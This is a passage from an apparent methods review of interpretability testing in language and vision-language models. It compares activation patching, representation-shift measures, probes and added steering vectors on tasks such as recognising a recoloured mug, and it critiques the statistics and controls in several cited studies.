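Testers could save a lot of computing time by patching only the layers with the largest shifts, but they might miss the layers that matter. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this risk in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*. They gave text-only language models maths problems containing six kinds of surface error, such as typing errors and words replaced by others that sound the same. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the average states for the clean and corrupted versions.

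They then took the problems that a model solved only in the clean version. They copied the clean state into the corrupted run, one layer at a time, and counted how many the model now solved. Copying all the layers gave a ceiling, and random noise gave a floor. They treated the patching results as confirmed only if the ceiling was at least 80%.

| Model | Ceiling (%) | Correlation between shift and repair across layers |
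|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100 | −0.881 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | −0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 65 at most | −0.752 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 0.389 |

In the two models that passed, copying worked best in early layers and the correlations were strongly negative. But neighbouring layers behave alike, and Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation has an effective sample size of only about 3 to 5. They still report p < 0.001 for both models. Even a perfect rank correlation across five independent layers would have a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017.

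The paper sets aside Gemma's positive correlation because Gemma failed the ceiling check. That is fair, but the paper also cites Mistral's negative correlation as support, although Mistral failed the same check. The result for Phi-3.5 is odd too. The paper describes its shift as large in the early layers and smaller later, and copying also worked best in the early layers, so a positive correlation would be less surprising. The description and the correlation are consistent only if the shift drops sharply after the first layer and then grows again.

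Llama's negative correlation may arise partly because the model writes a long solution. If the copy covers the problem's tokens at only one layer, each new word still draws on the corrupted states in the layers below. A deeper copy leaves more corrupted layers below it, so repair would tend to fall with depth. Since Llama's shift grows with depth, this would push the correlation between shift and repair in the negative direction.

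Labiosa and colleagues also trained adapters, small add-on modules meant to repair the damage, in groups of neighbouring layers. They conclude that the layers their diagnostics flagged were the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, however, the most harmful adapter was in layers 10–14, where it lowered performance by 5.3 percentage points. Adapters in layers 0–4 and 5–9, around where copying had worked best, also failed to help, but they lowered performance by only 1.4 and 0.9 points.

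Typing errors are also very different from recolouring a mug. They are spread through the text and can change the number of tokens, which may be why copying every layer didn't always restore the answer. The study is a good reason to patch layers with small shifts as well as those with large ones, but it can't show where a multimodal model uses colour.

### Meaningful image changes instead of noise

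Early patching studies of vision-language models corrupted the image with random noise and then restored parts of the clean run. Noise produces states unlike those from any real photograph. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the noise with pairs of real pictures that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model chooses between two named options. The researchers copy a token's state from the puppy run into the goat run and measure how much the probability of "puppy" rises.

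Golovanevsky and colleagues applied this method, NOTICE, to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using three datasets that cover objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions. When they changed the inputs with noise, only the last feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) seemed to matter. When they used image pairs instead, the middle blocks seemed to matter. They consider the second result more reliable, partly because studies of text models also point to the middle layers. That is weak support, since nobody knows independently which layers matter here. Pairs made with an image generator also gave much the same pattern as pairs from an existing dataset, which is more convincing.

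NOTICE also tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Three heads in BLIP mattered across all the datasets. NOTICE concluded from maps of where these heads attend that one of them links a word to the matching part of the picture. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both pictures and text mainly reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that would otherwise dominate it.

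Pictures from a dataset can differ in background as well as in the labelled property, so in *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited only the relevant region of each photograph. They outlined it with segmentation software, redrew it with an image editor, and discarded about 10% of the edited images after checking them by eye. They used 12,647 questions from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs. The questions concern attributes, objects or relations, and most are yes-or-no questions such as "Is the shirt blue?" For patching, they kept only cases where the edit changed the model's correct answer. Patching needs such cases, but the results therefore don't cover edits that left its answer unchanged.

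In LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, copying pointed to layers 5–10 for objects and layers 9–15 for attributes and relations. At the last token, the most influential attention block came before the most influential feed-forward block (layers 16 and 18 in LLaVA, layers 13 and 23 in InstructBLIP). Wang and colleagues suggest that attention retrieves the evidence and the feed-forward blocks turn it into an answer. Because colour is an attribute, layers 9–15 are a sensible place to look first in a colour test on a similar model.

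They also looked for heads that helped or harmed the answers, then strengthened the helpful ones and weakened the harmful ones. LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.5%, and its accuracy on attributes from 77.5% to 82.8%. They chose and tested the heads on the same questions, which inflates the gain. On POPE, a separate test of whether objects are present, the same changes raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 points. Another table in the paper gives LLaVA's starting average as 83.6%, so a difference of about one point means little.

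### Adding the average difference

Patching cannot change the answer when the model gives the same answer to both pictures. The tester can instead do what Lampinen and colleagues did in small networks, and add to a state the average difference *v* between states with and without the concept:

*h*_new = *h* + α*v*

Here α sets how much of the difference to add.

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) did this in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They computed each vector at the last token from 100 pairs and added it to one layer at a time, with α = 1. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's description of a picture showed the added concept. The success rates below are for the best layer, averaged over the six models.

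| Concept | Pictures compared | Success (%) | Faithfulness, range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Same picture, with and without the object | 58.7 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Visual style | Same picture, original and redrawn | 25.7 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Emotion | Different pictures, with contentment as the comparison | 75.4 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Abstract idea | Different pictures, showing opposite ideas | 25.3 | 0.78–0.88 |

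Faithfulness compares the change in the score for the concept's name when the vector is added to the run without the concept with the change when the model is shown the picture that has it. A value of 1 means the two changes are equal. This is a useful check on the intervention's strength, but a high value at the last token can be almost automatic. In the final layer, the scores are close to a weighted sum of the state, so adding the average difference reproduces most of the average change in scores, wherever the model first detected the concept.

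Only the first two kinds of concept use matched pairs, so the emotion vectors may also encode other differences between, say, frightening and peaceful photographs. Their higher success rate therefore doesn't show that models represent emotion more clearly than objects. The judge could also count a success if the original description already contained the concept and the new one kept it. Success rates should therefore be compared with the rate for descriptions produced after adding a random vector of the same length.

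Deng and colleagues also show that a model can use a concept for one purpose but not another. They built a vector from geometry diagrams with and without helpful extra lines. Adding this vector raised the scores for words such as "parallel" but not for actions such as "connect", and the models hardly improved at solving the problems. Similarly, if adding a blue vector makes a model say "blue", its later layers can respond to that direction, but the model may not use it in every task that involves colour.

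### Colour in the states, habit in the answer

A model shown a blue banana may still answer "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such models fail to detect the blue, or detect it but still give the usual colour. It tests ten models on 493 recoloured objects from *Pixels Versus Priors*. At the final layer, the colour in the picture scored higher than the usual colour in 58% of cases for InternVL2 and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision.

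For each object, the researchers measured the shift between the original and recoloured pictures at a layer before the model began to favour the visible colour. If the errors came from poor perception, the shift should be smaller when the model answered from habit. In the table, the shift ratio is the average shift when the model followed the picture divided by the average when it followed habit. The probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The last three columns give the percentage of answers that changed to the usual colour when the researchers copied states from the run with the original picture into the run with the recoloured one.

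| Model | Shift ratio | Probe AUC, early layer | All tokens copied | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 1.01 | 1.000 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 1.02 | 0.865 | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.20 | 0.939 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.00 | 0.995 | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.02 | 0.995 | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.96 | 1.000 | 63 | 51 | 1 |

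The ratios are close to 1 in most models, and the probes' confidence is almost the same whether or not the model followed the picture. This counts against weak perception as the cause of the errors. But the comparison lacks a nuisance edit, and the probe may be detecting that an object was recoloured rather than which colour it has. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more direct test.

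They also report that, across seven models, the final gap between the two colours' scores predicts success (correlation 0.847) but the size of the shift does not (0.198). The first correlation is nearly circular, because they define success as a gap above zero. The second compares raw distances across models whose states differ greatly in size.

The patching results need a similar correction. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues present the all-token copies as evidence that the chosen layer causes the answer, but such a copy replays the original-picture run and would produce the same first word at any layer. They also report that no copy changed an answer from the usual colour to the visible one, which we would expect because every copied state comes from a picture with the usual colour.

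At about layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5, copying only the image tokens changed 77% of answers, while copying only the text tokens changed 1%, so the model was still getting the colour from the image tokens at that depth. Copying only the last token changed 0–1% of answers across the models, presumably because the colour had not reached it yet. But these copies mostly changed answers that had followed the picture. They show that the models use visible colour when they answer correctly, but not how habit overrides the picture in the other cases.

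### Backup routes and unnatural states

Suppose two groups of tokens both carry the mug's colour, and the model says "blue" if either group signals blue. Copying red states into one group of the blue run doesn't change the answer, because the other group still signals blue, but copying blue states into one group of the red run does. If the model says "blue" only when both groups signal blue, only the first copy changes the answer. The tester should copy in both directions, and copy groups of tokens or layers together when single copies don't change the answer.

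Testing groups of tokens only one at a time can miss part of their effect. In Qwen2-VL, copying the text tokens changed no answers and copying the image tokens changed 57%, but copying both changed 82%. At least 25% of the answers therefore changed only when both groups were copied. The role of attention heads can also be hard to detect when processing is spread across many of them. When Wang and colleagues removed the ten heads that most helped LLaVA with attribute questions, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 75.0%.

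The timing of the intervention also matters. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked access to image tokens while Qwen2.5-VL-32B was answering counting questions. Step-by-step answers got worse, but short answers didn't, because the question tokens already held the information the model needed. In a related test, replacing the stored image states with those from another picture moved answers towards that picture's count, but the effect was smaller once the model had written down the relevant colours. Osaka and colleagues warn that an unchanged score doesn't show that the information is absent or unused, because other pathways may compensate. For the mug, the simplest approach is to ask for a one-word answer and patch before the model produces it.

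A successful intervention can also mislead if it creates a state the model never produces on its own. When the tester copies only the mug's tokens, the later layers receive tokens for a blue mug surrounded by tokens that still reflect a red one. Closely matched photographs limit this conflict, and unrelated pictures and noise make it worse. In a larger Qwen model that Labiosa and colleagues tested, random states repaired 20.5% of the failed problems, so some of the repair from clean states may not have depended on their content.

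Added vectors carry the same risk. With α = 5, Deng and colleagues found that success collapsed in the last layers, even though the scores for the target words kept rising. Even at α = 1, the average multiplier on the unnormalised probability of an object's name reached 5.2 × 10²¹ in one model. Some scores must therefore have risen by at least 50, far more than in an ordinary adjustment. Testers should start with small values of α, compare the altered states with those from real photographs, and check that the model still answers unrelated questions normally.

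### The order of the tests

Measuring the shift comes first because it takes the least compute. For 100 objects, it takes 300 runs, since each object needs an original, a colour edit and a nuisance edit, and it covers every layer at once. It may also reveal faulty edits before the tester relies on them. A probe comes next because it can use the same stored states. The tester trains it on some objects and tests it on others.

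Patching comes last because it needs a new run for every pair, layer and set of tokens. For 100 pairs, 32 layers and three sets of tokens, that is 9,600 runs in each direction. If that is too many runs, patching every fourth layer is safer than patching only the layers with the largest shifts.

The three tests can disagree at a given layer:

| Selective shift | Probe reads colour | Copy changes answer | Likely explanation | What to check next |
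|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The model doesn't use this state here, or has a backup | More tokens, several layers together, the opposite direction |
| Yes | No | Yes | The probe can't read the code, or the copy carries something else | Other probes, a copy along the colour direction only |
| Yes | No | No | The layer responds to something that goes with the edit, such as oddness | Directional consistency across objects |
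| No | Yes | Yes | The colour response is small beside the nuisance response, but the model uses it | Projection on the colour direction |
| No | Yes | No | The layer passes colour on without affecting this answer | A question that depends more on colour |
| No | No | Yes | The copy may be disrupting the model | Noise and unrelated-photograph controls |

If the shift and the probe both detect colour but the copy has no effect, the tester should first check that copying every token changes the answer. If it doesn't, the procedure is faulty. If it does, the tester should next copy all the image tokens instead of only the mug's, then add the question's tokens, and note when the answer changes. The tokens added at that point carry colour information that the answer depends on, possibly together with the tokens already copied.
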